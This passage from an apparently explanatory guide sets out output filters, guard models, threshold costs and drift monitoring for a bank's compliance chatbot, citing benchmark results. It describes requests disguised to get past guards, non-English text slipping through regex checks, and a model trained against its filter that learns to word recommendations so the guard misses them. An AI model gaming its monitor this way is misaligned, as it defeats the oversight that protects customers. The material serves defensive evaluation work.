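A person could check every alarm, but reading 2,440 replies at a minute each takes about 41 hours. A second guard could re-examine the flagged replies first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 405 breaches and only 40 false alarms, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would also release 45 breaches that the first guard had caught. Two guards often make mistakes on the same sentences, so the real gain would be smaller.

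### Measured error rates

The 90% and 2% in that example are generous compared with published test results. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents. For one part, a language model turned a 2025 report from FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, into rules. The model wrote requests that broke each rule, along with harmless requests on the same subject, then reworded the harmful ones to sound well-intentioned.

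The guards judged each request alone, and again together with a model's reply:

| Guard | Recall, request only | False-positive rate, request only | Recall, with reply | False-positive rate, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 75.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 59.3% | 0.0% | 42.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.3% | 46.6% | 32.9% | 32.8% |
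| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 55.7% | 0.8% | 49.8% | 0.6% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 34.5% | 11.5% | 35.2% | 2.7% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When the replies were included, Llama Guard 4 flagged harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so its flags were no help in telling them apart. Azure's filter flagged almost nothing, probably because it is meant for other kinds of harm. WildGuard did fairly well, but if 0.5% of conversations broke a rule, it would miss half of those violations and 71% of its flags would be false alarms.

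Granite Guardian's fall from 75% to 7% matters most for an output filter, which has to check replies. The replies may have made the disguised requests look like ordinary financial help. But the effect depends on the subject, since Kang and colleagues found that in programming and cybersecurity most guards did better on conversations than on single messages. The bank has to test a guard on the same form of text that the guard will check.

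These figures are only a rough guide for the bank. The harmful requests concerned crimes such as insider trading and money laundering, which are very different from a chatbot recommending a share fund. The guards also date from 2025 or earlier, and most check for fixed categories of harm. Kang and colleagues also found that even the best guards remained vulnerable to users who disguise a forbidden request.

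The closest successor, SafePyramid, reports how often a guard identifies exactly the right set of broken rules, but not its recall or false-positive rate. Feng and colleagues' figures for DynaGuard 8B on company-written rules give a recall of 69% and a precision of 88%, on a test where about half the examples broke a rule. That implies a false-positive rate of about 9%. If only 0.5% of replies broke a rule, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

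Pal and colleagues report much better production figures for Uber's filter, though its task is easier. They put wrongful blocks at no more than 1% and wrongful approvals at no more than 2%. But at those upper limits, if 0.5% of messages deserved blocking, only about a third of the blocked messages would deserve it.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A guard's scores for acceptable and unacceptable replies overlap, so no threshold sorts every reply correctly. Suppose a guard scores "You could do worse than the share fund", which is a recommendation, at 0.08, and "Some customers prefer the share fund", which isn't, at 0.12. With a threshold of 0.05, the guard stops both replies, and with a threshold of 0.15, it lets both through. With a threshold of 0.1, it lets the recommendation through and stops the acceptable reply.

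Changing the information given to the guard can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. In Uber's tests, revising the list of permitted tasks lowered wrongful approvals from 9.9% to 4.7% without raising wrongful blocks. Adding the list of forbidden behaviour lowered wrongful approvals further, to 2.0%, but more than doubled wrongful blocks, a trade-off similar to that of lowering the threshold. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* also found that stating a policy's boundaries explicitly improved detection and reduced false alarms. The bank should therefore improve the wording of its rules before it adjusts the threshold.

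After that, the choice depends on what each error costs. For $N$ replies, the total is

$$\text{cost} = N\left[\pi(1-R)\,C_{\text{breach}} + (1-\pi)F\,C_{\text{false alarm}}\right]$$

The table applies this to the bank's 100,000 replies and 500 breaches, with invented error rates and a false alarm as the unit of cost:

| Threshold | Breaches missed | Acceptable replies stopped | Cost if a breach costs 9 | Cost if a breach costs 50 |
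|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | 100 | 1,900 | 10,100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 500 | 1,400 | 5,500 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,990 | 2,440 | 4,490 |
| 0.003 | 15 | 7,960 | 8,095 | 8,710 |

The bank should choose a threshold of 0.1 if a breach costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 0.02 if it costs 50 times as much. The earlier formula, which divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the two costs, gives the same thresholds when the guard's scores match real frequencies. If the scores are unreliable, the bank can still build a table like this from labelled replies and choose the row with the lowest cost.

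Among these four thresholds, 0.02 is the cheapest whenever a breach costs between about 30 and 170 times as much as a false alarm. The bank can therefore choose it without knowing whether the ratio is 50 or 100, which helps because a precise figure for the cost of a breach would be hard to get.

Some common summary scores would mislead the bank. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* compares models using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. J doesn't depend directly on how rare breaches are, so it is useful for comparing guards across tests. In the table, though, J is highest at 0.003, where the guard stops nearly 8,000 acceptable replies to catch 35 more breaches than at 0.02. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall, which is 5 replies here, and a percentage point of the false-positive rate, which is 995.

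How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the software does next. If it only generates another draft, the customer waits a second or two longer and may not notice. If it sends a refusal, the customer gets no answer. The bank could therefore use a low threshold for generating a new draft and a higher one for withholding the reply.

### Missing sentences

A filter that checks only for forbidden content cannot detect when a required sentence is missing, so even an empty reply would pass every ban the bank could write.

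The bank's check for rule 2 looks for the disclosure only in replies that contain "%" or "per cent". Suppose the chatbot writes, "On your £8,000 you'd earn £328 in a year." That is the 4.1% rate expressed in pounds, and the customer can easily work out the percentage. The code doesn't recognise it as a rate, so it doesn't check for the disclosure.

The template described earlier, in which the software fills in each rate and adds the disclosure, would solve this if it also covered interest calculations. A simpler alternative is to add the disclosure to any reply that contains a number or the word "interest".

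Other omissions take judgement to detect. A reply about the one-year account might give the rate and the disclosure but leave out that the customer can't withdraw her money early. For common questions, the bank can write a short list of what each answer must contain and have a guard check the reply against it. The same kind of list made COPAL's judge much more accurate.

### Breaches spread over several messages

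A chatbot can give personal advice without any single message containing it. It might first offer general information, such as "People who need their money within five years usually keep it in savings accounts." The customer then says that she'll need hers in three years and asks what that means for her. The chatbot replies, "You're in that group." This reply contains no product name or recommendation, but combined with the first message it amounts to advice to keep her money in a savings account.

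A guard given the whole conversation can catch this, but the bank should have it check whether the *latest* reply breaks a rule, given the earlier turns. If the guard checks whether the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, one early breach will make it flag every later reply.

Longer inputs can exceed a filter's length limit. Uber's filter checks messages one at a time, yet 2.1% of its traffic is over the limit and automatically rejected. A bank that sends whole conversations to its guard would reach such a limit more often, and the customers with the longest conversations would be affected. The bank could instead send the most recent messages with a short record of facts that make advice personal, such as the customer's age, savings and plans.

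Marketing emails can combine in the same way. An email on Monday reports that the share fund grew by 9% last year, and one on Thursday asks, "Why let your savings stand still?" Each might pass the filter on its own, so someone should review the whole series before the bank sends the first email.

### Text the customer has already read

If a reply appears word by word, the software can delete it after a failed check, but the customer may already have read it, acted on it or taken a screenshot, and deleting it draws attention to it.

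Checking the unfinished text doesn't fully solve this, because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. A guard that receives "You can't lose" will probably stop the reply, even if the full sentence would have been "You can't lose access to your old statements." It might also pass "The share fund has done well this year" before the model adds "so I'd start there."

For chat, the best remedy is usually to hold the reply until all of it has been checked. A reply of 120 tokens takes two seconds to generate at 60 tokens a second, and the chat window can show that an answer is coming. For longer texts, the bank could release one paragraph at a time, after checking it together with everything before it. This limits what a customer can see too early, but it doesn't help when a later paragraph turns one already released into a breach.

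### Filters left behind by a rule change

If the bank updates the disclosure sentence in the prompt but not in the filter, the software adds the old sentence to replies that already contain the new one. The shared file suggested earlier prevents this. But after a rule change the bank also has to update the guard's written policy, the replies that staff wrote in advance and the labelled examples used to test the guard. If it doesn't correct those labels, the guard will score better on the tests by enforcing the old rule.

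Scheduled messages are easy to overlook. An email may pass every check on Friday, but the rules could change before it goes out on Monday, so the software should check it again just before sending.

New rules are often exceptions to old ones, and guards handle exceptions badly. In SafePyramid, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the condition wasn't met. If the bank drops the disclosure for customers who already hold a fixed-rate account, a guard might allow a reply without it to anyone who mentions "fixed".

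Breaking up the task helps a great deal. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open guard models, read a whole policy with exceptions, it found exactly the right set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached, it succeeded in 42.3%, which is still far too low to rely on. If code can test the condition of an exception, such as whether a customer's account has a fixed rate, the bank should use code for that check.

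Uber's procedure for changing a filter is a good model. Staff edit a copy of the policy, never the one in use, and test it on clear-cut cases, attacks and a sample of real traffic. They leave the examples that prompted the change out of the test. After a person reviews the result, the new version runs in shadow mode, then begins to block messages for a small share of traffic. The old version stays ready in case something goes wrong. Pal and colleagues warn that disagreements between the two versions only identify cases to review, and someone still has to decide which version was right.

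### Refusals and rewrites in the wrong voice

A filter with the error rates in the earlier example stops 2,440 of every 100,000 replies. If each of those customers receives the same stock refusal, it may be the sentence the bank sends most often, yet it may have been written without the style guide in mind. For example, "I am unable to process your request" breaks none of the strict rules, but it's a cold answer to someone who has just asked about her late husband's account.

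The Virgin Money incident was embarrassing largely because of how the chatbot worded its refusal. If it had written "Sorry, I didn't follow that. Could you put it another way?", Birch might have rephrased his question and thought no more about it. Because many filter alarms are false, a refusal should never accuse the customer of anything.

The bank's writers should write several refusals for each rule, each offering a next step. For rule 3, one might be "I can't tell you which account to choose, but I can explain how each one works." The software can pick one written for the relevant rule and avoid repeating it within a conversation.

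Filters also block many messages that deserve a partial answer. In Uber's tests, the filter blocked 92.2% of the messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. Blocking the whole message may be right when it hides an attack, but a customer who asks for today's rate and for advice in the same message should still get the rate.

Errors in rewrites can be harder to notice. A model that removes a recommendation may also change the tone of the rest of the reply, as the models in van Nuenen's study did when they made personal stories more formal. The result complies with rule 3 but no longer sounds like the bank. The rewriting model's prompt therefore needs to include the voice rules and some sample replies, and its output has to pass the voice checks as well as the compliance checks.

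### Other languages

The bank wrote its filters for English, but its chatbot will probably answer a customer in whatever language she uses. The exact checks then fail in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the check for rule 2 doesn't recognise "4.1 y cant", which is Welsh for 4.1 per cent.

Even a name in English letters can get past the filter. The Chinese phrase "您在Northgate的存款" ("your savings at Northgate") has no spaces around the name. Python treats Chinese characters as letters, so the check for rule 1 handles the phrase as one long word and finds no match. The check for rule 6 also misses the wide exclamation mark used in Chinese, "！", because it is a different character from the English one.

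Guard models may be able to process a language other than English but make more mistakes in it, so an error rate measured in English doesn't carry over. The system can translate each reply into English before checking it, but the translation could soften a recommendation or drop the word that made it one.

A small bank is probably best off supporting only the languages it can test. Each language needs an approved translation of the disclosure, its own word lists and a set of replies labelled by fluent speakers. In any other language, the software can send a short message that a native speaker has written in advance and offer to connect the customer with a person.

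## The layers tested on the same rules, and combined

Most of the studies so far test only one control, and each study uses its own models and rules, so their results don't show which control works best. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several controls on the same company rules.

### Eight companies and 5,920 questions

They invented eight organisations, including a carmaker, a healthcare provider and a financial company called FinSecure, and wrote lists of permitted and forbidden topics for each. Some of the bans resemble the savings bank's rules. The carmaker's chatbot must not mention other manufacturers, and FinSecure's must not give investment advice.

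Language models wrote four kinds of question to test these rules. The examples in this table are invented ones for the savings bank:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 384 | "What does the one-year account pay?" |
| Borderline (allowed, but looks forbidden) | 2,177 | "Before I put everything in your share fund, where can I read about its risks?" |
| Plainly forbidden | 516 | "Should I put half my savings in the share fund?" |
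| Disguised (forbidden, but looks allowed) | 2,843 | "My novel's heroine is 58 and has £20,000. Which of your accounts should she pick?" |

Each chatbot had a system prompt containing its company's rules, and a language model graded the replies. A reply was correct if it broke no rule and either answered an allowed question or explicitly refused a forbidden one.

With the system prompt alone, seven models correctly handled at least 97% of the plainly allowed questions, but only 13% to 40% of the plainly forbidden ones and 3% to 20% of the disguised ones. Choi and colleagues give the 13% to 40% range for disguised requests in their abstract, but in their results tables it applies to the plainly forbidden ones. Supplying relevant company documents with each question made little difference.

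The researchers then tried three additions, one at a time, on five of the models. These are the ranges of correct replies:

| Control | Plainly allowed | Borderline | Plainly forbidden | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 98–100% | 80–97% | 13–40% | 3–20% |
| With an order to refuse at once | 99% | 79–96% | 12–38% | 4–20% |
| With eight example answers | 98–100% | 69–98% | 18–44% | 5–34% |
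| With a screen on requests | 93–95% | 35–38% | 97% | 54–61% |

The instruction to refuse barely helped, and four of the five models did slightly worse with it on plainly forbidden requests. The example answers helped four models with both kinds of forbidden request, but Llama 3.3 became much worse at borderline questions.

The screen was a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, that read each request before it reached the chatbot and blocked those it classed as forbidden. It stopped nearly all the plainly forbidden requests, but on the harder questions it blocked more of the borderline requests, which were allowed (61%), than of the disguised forbidden ones (54%). Its decisions seem to have depended on how a request looked, which is the weakness these questions were meant to expose.

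A different screening model would not have solved this. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 85% of the disguised requests but also 72% of the borderline ones. Gemma 3 4B blocked 14% of the disguised requests and 39% of the borderline ones.

### Adapters tested on an unfamiliar company

Choi and colleagues also trained adapters for two small models on 4,121 correct replies from seven of the companies, then tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. The last row gives the screen's own decisions on the same company's questions:

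| Control | Plainly allowed | Borderline | Plainly forbidden | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt alone | 97% | 86% | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with adapter | 97% | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompt alone | 100% | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, with adapter | 87% | 94% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano screen | 90% | 24% | 100% | 84% |

The adapters caught fewer forbidden requests than the screen but handled borderline questions far better. This is encouraging for training, because the training examples did not include this company's rules. But the test covered only one company and no large models. The same judge had also given every training reply full marks, so the models may partly have learned to refuse in a form the judge would count.

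### When a harmless reply counts as a failure

The failure rates for prompting look very high compared with those in other studies. In PBSuite, models clearly broke at most 3.9% of the rules when a single message asked for something forbidden, and COPAL's error rates on single-rule questions were similar.

Much of the difference may come from the requirement to refuse explicitly. Suppose a customer asks whether to put half her savings in the share fund, and the chatbot answers, "The fund can fall as well as rise. One of our advisers can go through your options with you." This answer makes no recommendation, but it doesn't explicitly refuse to make one, so the judge could count it as a failure. The carmaker even instructed its chatbot, in the system prompt, to "politely redirect" forbidden requests.

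Choi and colleagues give this breakdown of the replies to forbidden requests:

| Reply | Plainly forbidden | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and broke no rule (correct) | 25.8% | 9.2% |
| Did not refuse, but broke no rule | 63.1% | 65.7% |
| Did not refuse and broke a rule | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Refused, but still broke a rule | 0.7% | 0.6% |

By this count, 85% of the failures on plain requests and 72% of those on disguised requests broke no rule. The breach rates were about 11% for plain requests and 25% for disguised ones. The refusal requirement could therefore explain most of the gap for plain requests, although 11% is still well above PBSuite's figures.

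The researchers instead interpret the second row as evidence that the models didn't recognise the requests as forbidden. The breach rates may also be too low, because the judge's prompt contained the reply and the company's policies but not the customer's question. A reply such as "Yes, that would suit you" is hard to assess without the question.

Another analysis in the same paper suggests more breaches. GPT-5 mini classified nearly all of four models' failed replies to disguised requests as some type of violation. Of GPT-5's failed replies, 62% were refusals followed by the forbidden content. These results are hard to reconcile with a breakdown in which most failures broke no rule, so the breach rate for disguised requests remains unclear. The bank should record refusals and breaches separately in its own tests.

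The scoring also favours the screen, since every request it blocks counts as a refusal. If the bank instead counted only breaches, and requests that got past the screen led to breaches at the usual rate, screening would cut breaches from 11% to about 0.4% on plain requests. On disguised requests it would cut them from 25% to about 12%, a modest gain for a control that blocks 61% of borderline questions.

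All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the bank would need to repeat the test on a current model.

### Checking the reply instead of the request

The screen in that study was never applied to replies, so the results provide little evidence about output filters. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, placing the same Microsoft filter before the model, after it, or in both positions. They used 1,250 conversations of one request and one reply, many of them about violence, hate, sex or self-harm, and people labelled the results. A reply counted as useful if it was harmless and relevant, which included refusals that addressed the particular request.

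| What the filter checked | Useful replies shown | Harmful replies shown | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 46 | 0 |
| Requests | 47.8% | 16 | 41 |
| Replies | 85.7% | 30 | 26 |
| Requests and replies | 45.8% | 12 | 65 |
| Replies, with flagged ones rewritten | 95.0% | 30 | 0 |

The check on requests blocked 622 conversations. Most would have ended well anyway, because the models usually responded safely to harmful requests. The chatbot can also respond safely to many questions about savings. A customer who asks "Should I put half in the share fund?" is asking for something rule 3 forbids, but the chatbot can give a helpful reply that complies with the rule. For rule 3, the bank should therefore check the reply.

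More harmful replies got through, however, because the reply check missed 30 of 46. The difference in blocking would also be much smaller in ordinary use. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real requests, switching from both checks to the reply check alone reduced the share of blocked conversations only from 0.149% to 0.114%.

Rewriting recovered nearly all the conversations that the reply filter had blocked. A small model rewrote each flagged reply in about half a second on average, and the filter then checked the new version. 117 rewritten replies passed, and people judged all of them safe and relevant. The filter missed 30 harmful replies, so these were never rewritten.

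The rewrites also had faults that matter for a brand. In a sample of 72 rewritten refusals, 39% contained "violates our policy" and 38% contained "I can't assist". Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm omitted crisis line details that were in the original reply. The bank's rewriting prompt should therefore list information to keep, such as the number for its bereavement team.

### No full comparison for voice

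Neither study scored tone, and no published test seems to compare training, prompting and filtering on voice. Marquardt and Brule come closest, but they measured tone by reading ease alone and didn't test a filter. Their small fine-tuned model outscored even a commercial model given only a system prompt, and its answers stayed close in meaning to the expected ones.

A filter that rewrites replies needs its own voice test, in which readers compare each reply before and after rewriting. Even when van Nuenen told models to preserve the author's voice, a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 35%.

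### How much a second layer removes

Suppose a share $v$ of the model's drafts break a rule, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those breaches. The share of replies that reach customers with a breach is

$$b = v \times m$$

If 2% of drafts break rule 3 and the filter misses 10% of those breaches, 200 of every 100,000 replies reach customers with a breach. If the filter misses 40%, the number rises to 800.

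The result is correct only if $m$ applies to the breaches this model makes. A published test usually measures $m$ on somebody else's examples, which may be easier to catch. Good training and a good prompt tend to remove blatant recommendations first, leaving sentences such as "You could do worse than the share fund".

This number matters because published miss rates vary widely. In two sets of finance rules tested by Kang and colleagues, Amazon's guard missed about 52% of the harmful conversations in which the model had not refused. At that rate, the bank's 2% would fall only to about 1%. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a guard given a general description of the assistant missed 25.0% of off-topic messages, and one given a revised list of permitted tasks missed 4.7%. Those rates would reduce the bank's 2% to 0.5% and 0.09%, although off-topic messages are easier to recognise than advice.

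With two filters, the second matters only for breaches that the first has missed:

$$b = v \times m_1 \times m_{2 \mid 1}$$

Here $m_{2 \mid 1}$ is the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses. It equals the second filter's overall miss rate only if the two filters make their mistakes independently. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the request check missed 16 of the 46 harmful replies and the reply check missed 30. If these misses were independent, about 10 harmful replies would have passed both checks, but 12 did. In a second test on public data, the expected number under independence was 7.5 and the actual number was 11.

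These counts are too small to measure the overlap precisely. The two checks blocked 41 and 26 safe requests separately and 65 when combined, so they had only two false alarms in common. The second check therefore added nearly all its false alarms, but it caught somewhat fewer extra breaches than multiplication would predict.

### Can a model guard itself?

In the Swiss cheese model of safety, each layer has holes, and an error gets through only where the holes line up. Baracaldo argues that a language model is more like a doughnut, a single layer with a hole in it. Training may shrink the hole and a prompt may offer guidance, but neither adds a second layer.

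The calculation supports her argument, with a qualification. If the model wrote "You could do worse than the share fund" because it classifies this as general information, it will probably pass the sentence when checking it. For such errors, $m$ is close to 100% and the 2% barely falls. But if the model broke the rule because the instruction was far back in a long conversation, a separate check with the rule next to the reply might catch the error. If self-checking caught 40% of all breaches, 1.2% would remain.

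A self-check can therefore be useful without being an independent layer. Using a different model doesn't guarantee independence either, because both models may have learned the same mistaken idea of what counts as advice. The bank has to collect breaches by its own writer model and measure how many each possible guard catches. Attacks are another reason to use a different model, because a message that tricks the writer may also trick a copy of it.

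For the strict rules, an exact check avoids the problem, because $m$ is zero for whatever the code tests.

### Training a model against its own filter

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that using a guard's verdicts as a training reward can make the guard less reliable. Suppose the bank's guard stops replies that score 0.5 or more for risk. A model rewarded for passing gains nothing by lowering a score of 0.6 any further than 0.49. It may learn to replace "I'd move the money" with "Plenty of people in your position would move the money", which is still a recommendation but harder to detect.

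More breaches could then reach customers even though the model breaks the rule less often. For example, if training cut the breach rate from 5% to 2% but raised the guard's miss rate from 10% to 40%, the breaches that reach customers would rise from 0.5% to 0.8% of all replies.

Ball and Haupt instead reward replies that the guard can classify with confidence:

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ scores how useful the reply is, and $t$ is the guard's probability that it is unsafe. The second term is smallest when $t$ is at the threshold and grows as $t$ moves away from it in either direction. Even a clearly unsafe reply can therefore earn this part of the reward, because the guard will stop it. In tests of four small and medium-sized models, the replies that got past the filter became less harmful for every model. For Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness did not fall significantly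 for any of the models.

The researchers compared these models with untrained ones, not with models trained simply to pass the filter, so the study is better evidence for the remedy than for the problem. The bank can avoid the problem by keeping the guard's verdicts out of training or by measuring the miss rate again after training.

### The six rules by layer

The times in this table are estimates and leave out approval by the bank's compliance team:

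| Rule | Strongest control | What the bank can promise | Main cost | Time to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No competitor names | Exact check on the finished reply | No published reply contains a listed name in a form the code recognises | Innocent matches, such as street names | Minutes |
| 2. Disclosure sentence | Template that inserts each rate and adds the sentence | Every rate from the template comes with the current wording | Building the template, including for interest in pounds | Minutes for new wording, days for a new trigger |
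| 3. No personal recommendations | Prompt with sample answers, then a separate guard model on the reply | A measured breach rate | Extra computation, false alarms and labelled test replies | Minutes to edit, days to test |
| 4. No implied guarantee | The same, with its own guard check | A measured breach rate | The same | Minutes to edit, days to test |
| 5. Warm and plain, never jokey | Prompt with samples, or training if readers prefer the result | A measured resemblance to the staff's writing | A longer prompt, or training and retesting | Minutes for a prompt, days or weeks for training |
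| 6. No exclamation marks, short sentences | Exact check, with a new draft after a failure | Every published reply passes the check | Extra drafts and a fallback message | Minutes |

The short editing times for rules 3 and 4 depend on a guard that accepts written policies, such as DynaGuard. DynaGuard's weights are public, so a bank can run it on its own machines and keep customers' chats there. Hoover and colleagues stress this advantage for banking and medicine.

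Before testing a new rule, the bank should check whether it conflicts with existing ones. Pal and colleagues resolve any overlap between their lists of permitted and forbidden tasks, so each task falls under one clear rule. Otherwise, "Explain the share fund" and "don't discuss investments" would give the guard contradictory instructions.

Replacing the guard itself takes longer than editing its policy. If the bank also rewrites flagged replies, it has to collect and label examples that the new guard flags, adjust the rewriting prompt and retest the whole system, as Hu and colleagues describe.

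When training causes a fault, a layer that is quicker to change can suppress it temporarily, as OpenAI's prompt instruction against goblins did. If the bank's fine-tuned model learned to say "rest assured", the bank could ban the phrase in the prompt and the exact check the same day, then correct the training examples before the next version.

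## Human review of drift over time

Release drift happens when outputs gradually move away from the intended voice or rules over weeks or months, and it can happen even if every message passes its checks. The bank can ban "rest assured" within a day, but somebody first has to notice that the phrase has become common, which is hard because each reply containing it may be acceptable by itself. OpenAI's goblins were an example of drift, and users and staff were the first to notice them.

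### Where release drift comes from

*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing corporate AI systems, warns that suppliers update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes. In its example, a travel assistant has recommended non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but sometimes fails to after an unannounced update. The software reports no error, and the problem has lasted for weeks by the time somebody traces the falling satisfaction scores to it.

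*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a possible case of drift. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect the supplier made an unannounced change, but a model's output also varies from run to run, and a single repeat isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The bank can also cause drift by editing the prompt. Suppose somebody adds "Acknowledge how the customer feels" after a complaint in March, and another team adds "Mention the app where it would help" in June. Both edits are sensible and pass their tests, but by December the chatbot answers a question about branch opening hours with a sentence of sympathy, the hours and an advert for the app.

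Replies can also drift because source documents, products or customers' messages change. If the software supplies product pages with each question, and the marketing team rewrites those pages in a livelier style, the replies may become livelier. A new product brings questions that no sample reply covers. After a cut in interest rates, more customers will be angry, and the share of off-voice replies may rise even though nobody has changed the system. Reviewers' standards can also shift, so they may report drift in replies that haven't changed.

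Filters miss gradual changes because they compare each reply with a rule, not with last month's replies. If the average sentence grows from 12 words to 18, every reply can still pass the 20-word check for rule 6. Similarly, a phrase like "rest assured" is harmless in one reply but becomes a verbal tic when it appears in 40% of them. The filters' logs are still useful because a rise in the share of drafts that fail a check, say from 3% to 5%, shows that something has changed, even if no customer has seen a bad reply.

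### Running the same questions at every change

A reference set is a fixed list of test questions that the bank asks its chatbot again whenever something changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running it automatically after a change to the model, prompt templates or document ranking, and after any major update to the documents. The wording of the replies may differ, as long as there are no new faults such as factual errors or weaker refusals. Because some updates are unannounced, *AI Assurance* recommends running such tests continuously as well.

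The bank's set might contain 500 items. Most would be ordinary questions, but the set should also include questions that involve several rules, 20-message conversations about bereavement or debt, and every question that has caused a fault before.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple first comparison between version $t$ and the next one:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

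$g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for question $x$, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a person. If 30 of the bank's 500 outcomes differ after an update, $D$ is 6%. Some of those changes may be improvements, but staff know which 30 replies to read first. $D$ can't detect a change of content within the same type of outcome. If an answer changes from "Share funds can fall" to "You can't lose", $D$ stays the same, so the bank has to score the replies as well.

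The bank also needs to know how much the outcomes vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times. The bank could start by running its current version twice. If 25 of the 500 outcomes differ between those two runs, 30 differences after an update are unremarkable. The study left out refusals, but the bank should count them, because new refusals are among the changes it is looking for.

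For verdicts on voice, the bank can compare how many questions changed in each direction. Suppose 12 that used to pass now fail, and 4 that used to fail now pass. If the update made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a decline. For a strict compliance rule, a single new failure is enough reason to stop and investigate.

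If the bank changes the model and the prompt at the same time, it won't know which one caused a fault. *AI Assurance* treats this as the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each change separately first. The bank should therefore test the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt before testing the new model and new prompt together.

A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because staff adjust the prompt until the answers to all 500 questions pass, while customers start asking about other things. *RADE* recommends a second, fresh set, which the bank could draw from recent conversations after removing customers' details.

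### What a clean sample proves

The reference set covers only questions that somebody chose, so people also need to read a random sample of what customers received. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random replies and finds no breach of rule 3. If the true breach rate is $p$, the chance of a clean sample of $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

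If reviewers find no breaches in 300 replies, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%. The bank can then rule out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would have no breaches 22% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 replies without finding a breach. One breach among the 300 replies would raise the bound to 1.6%.

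These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read. If they catch only 60%, a sample of 300 replies with no breaches found is equivalent to one of only 180, and the bound rises to about 1.7%.

Reviewers learn more from the same amount of reading when they target the sample. Suppose 5% of the bank's replies mention share funds, and reviewers read 300 of those without finding a breach. The breach rate in this group is then below about 1%, so breaches of this kind make up less than 0.05% of all replies. With a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 replies without finding a breach to get the same assurance.

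The bank could choose which other replies to target by drawing on a list in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a proposal from the body that oversees American brokers. The list includes complex products, recommendations, performance figures, messages tailored to one person, and products or methods with a history of problems. The bank still needs the random sample to find breaches where nobody expects them. It should report the two samples separately, because the risky replies would inflate the overall breach rate.

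### A real shift or a bad week

Suppose reviewers normally judge 4% of replies to be off-voice, and they read 400 random replies a week. The expected count is 16, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}$, or 3.9. A three-sigma control chart signals when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average:

$$16 + 3 \times 3.9 = 27.8$$

The chart therefore signals at 28. Ordinary variation produces a count of 22 or more in about one week out of 12. A count of 22 would worry a manager who expected 16, but the chart keeps the bank from rewriting its prompt each time.

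The chart is slow to detect modest changes, however. If the true rate rises to 6%, the expected count is 24, and the count reaches 28 in only about 23% of weeks. A cumulative-sum chart does better because it carries evidence from one week to the next:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + X_t - 20)$$

Here $X_t$ is the number of off-voice replies in week $t$, and 20 is halfway between the normal count and the count the bank wants to detect. The sum starts at zero, and the chart signals when the sum reaches 10. Counts of 25, 22 and 24 in three consecutive weeks produce sums of 5, 7 and 11, so the chart signals in the third week, although no single count reaches 28.

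| True off-voice rate | Average time to a signal, three-sigma chart | Average time to a signal, cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (false alarm) | about 290 weeks | about 380 weeks |
| 5% | about 21 weeks | about 11 weeks |
| 6% | 4.4 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

The cumulative-sum chart raises slightly fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detects a rise to 5% in about half the time. The bank could run both, because the three-sigma chart detects a sudden jump just as well and is easier to explain.

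Neither chart suits rare compliance breaches. If 0.1% of replies break rule 3, a weekly sample of 400 will contain a breach in only about one week out of three. The bank should investigate each breach instead of waiting for a trend.

### How far to trust the reviewers

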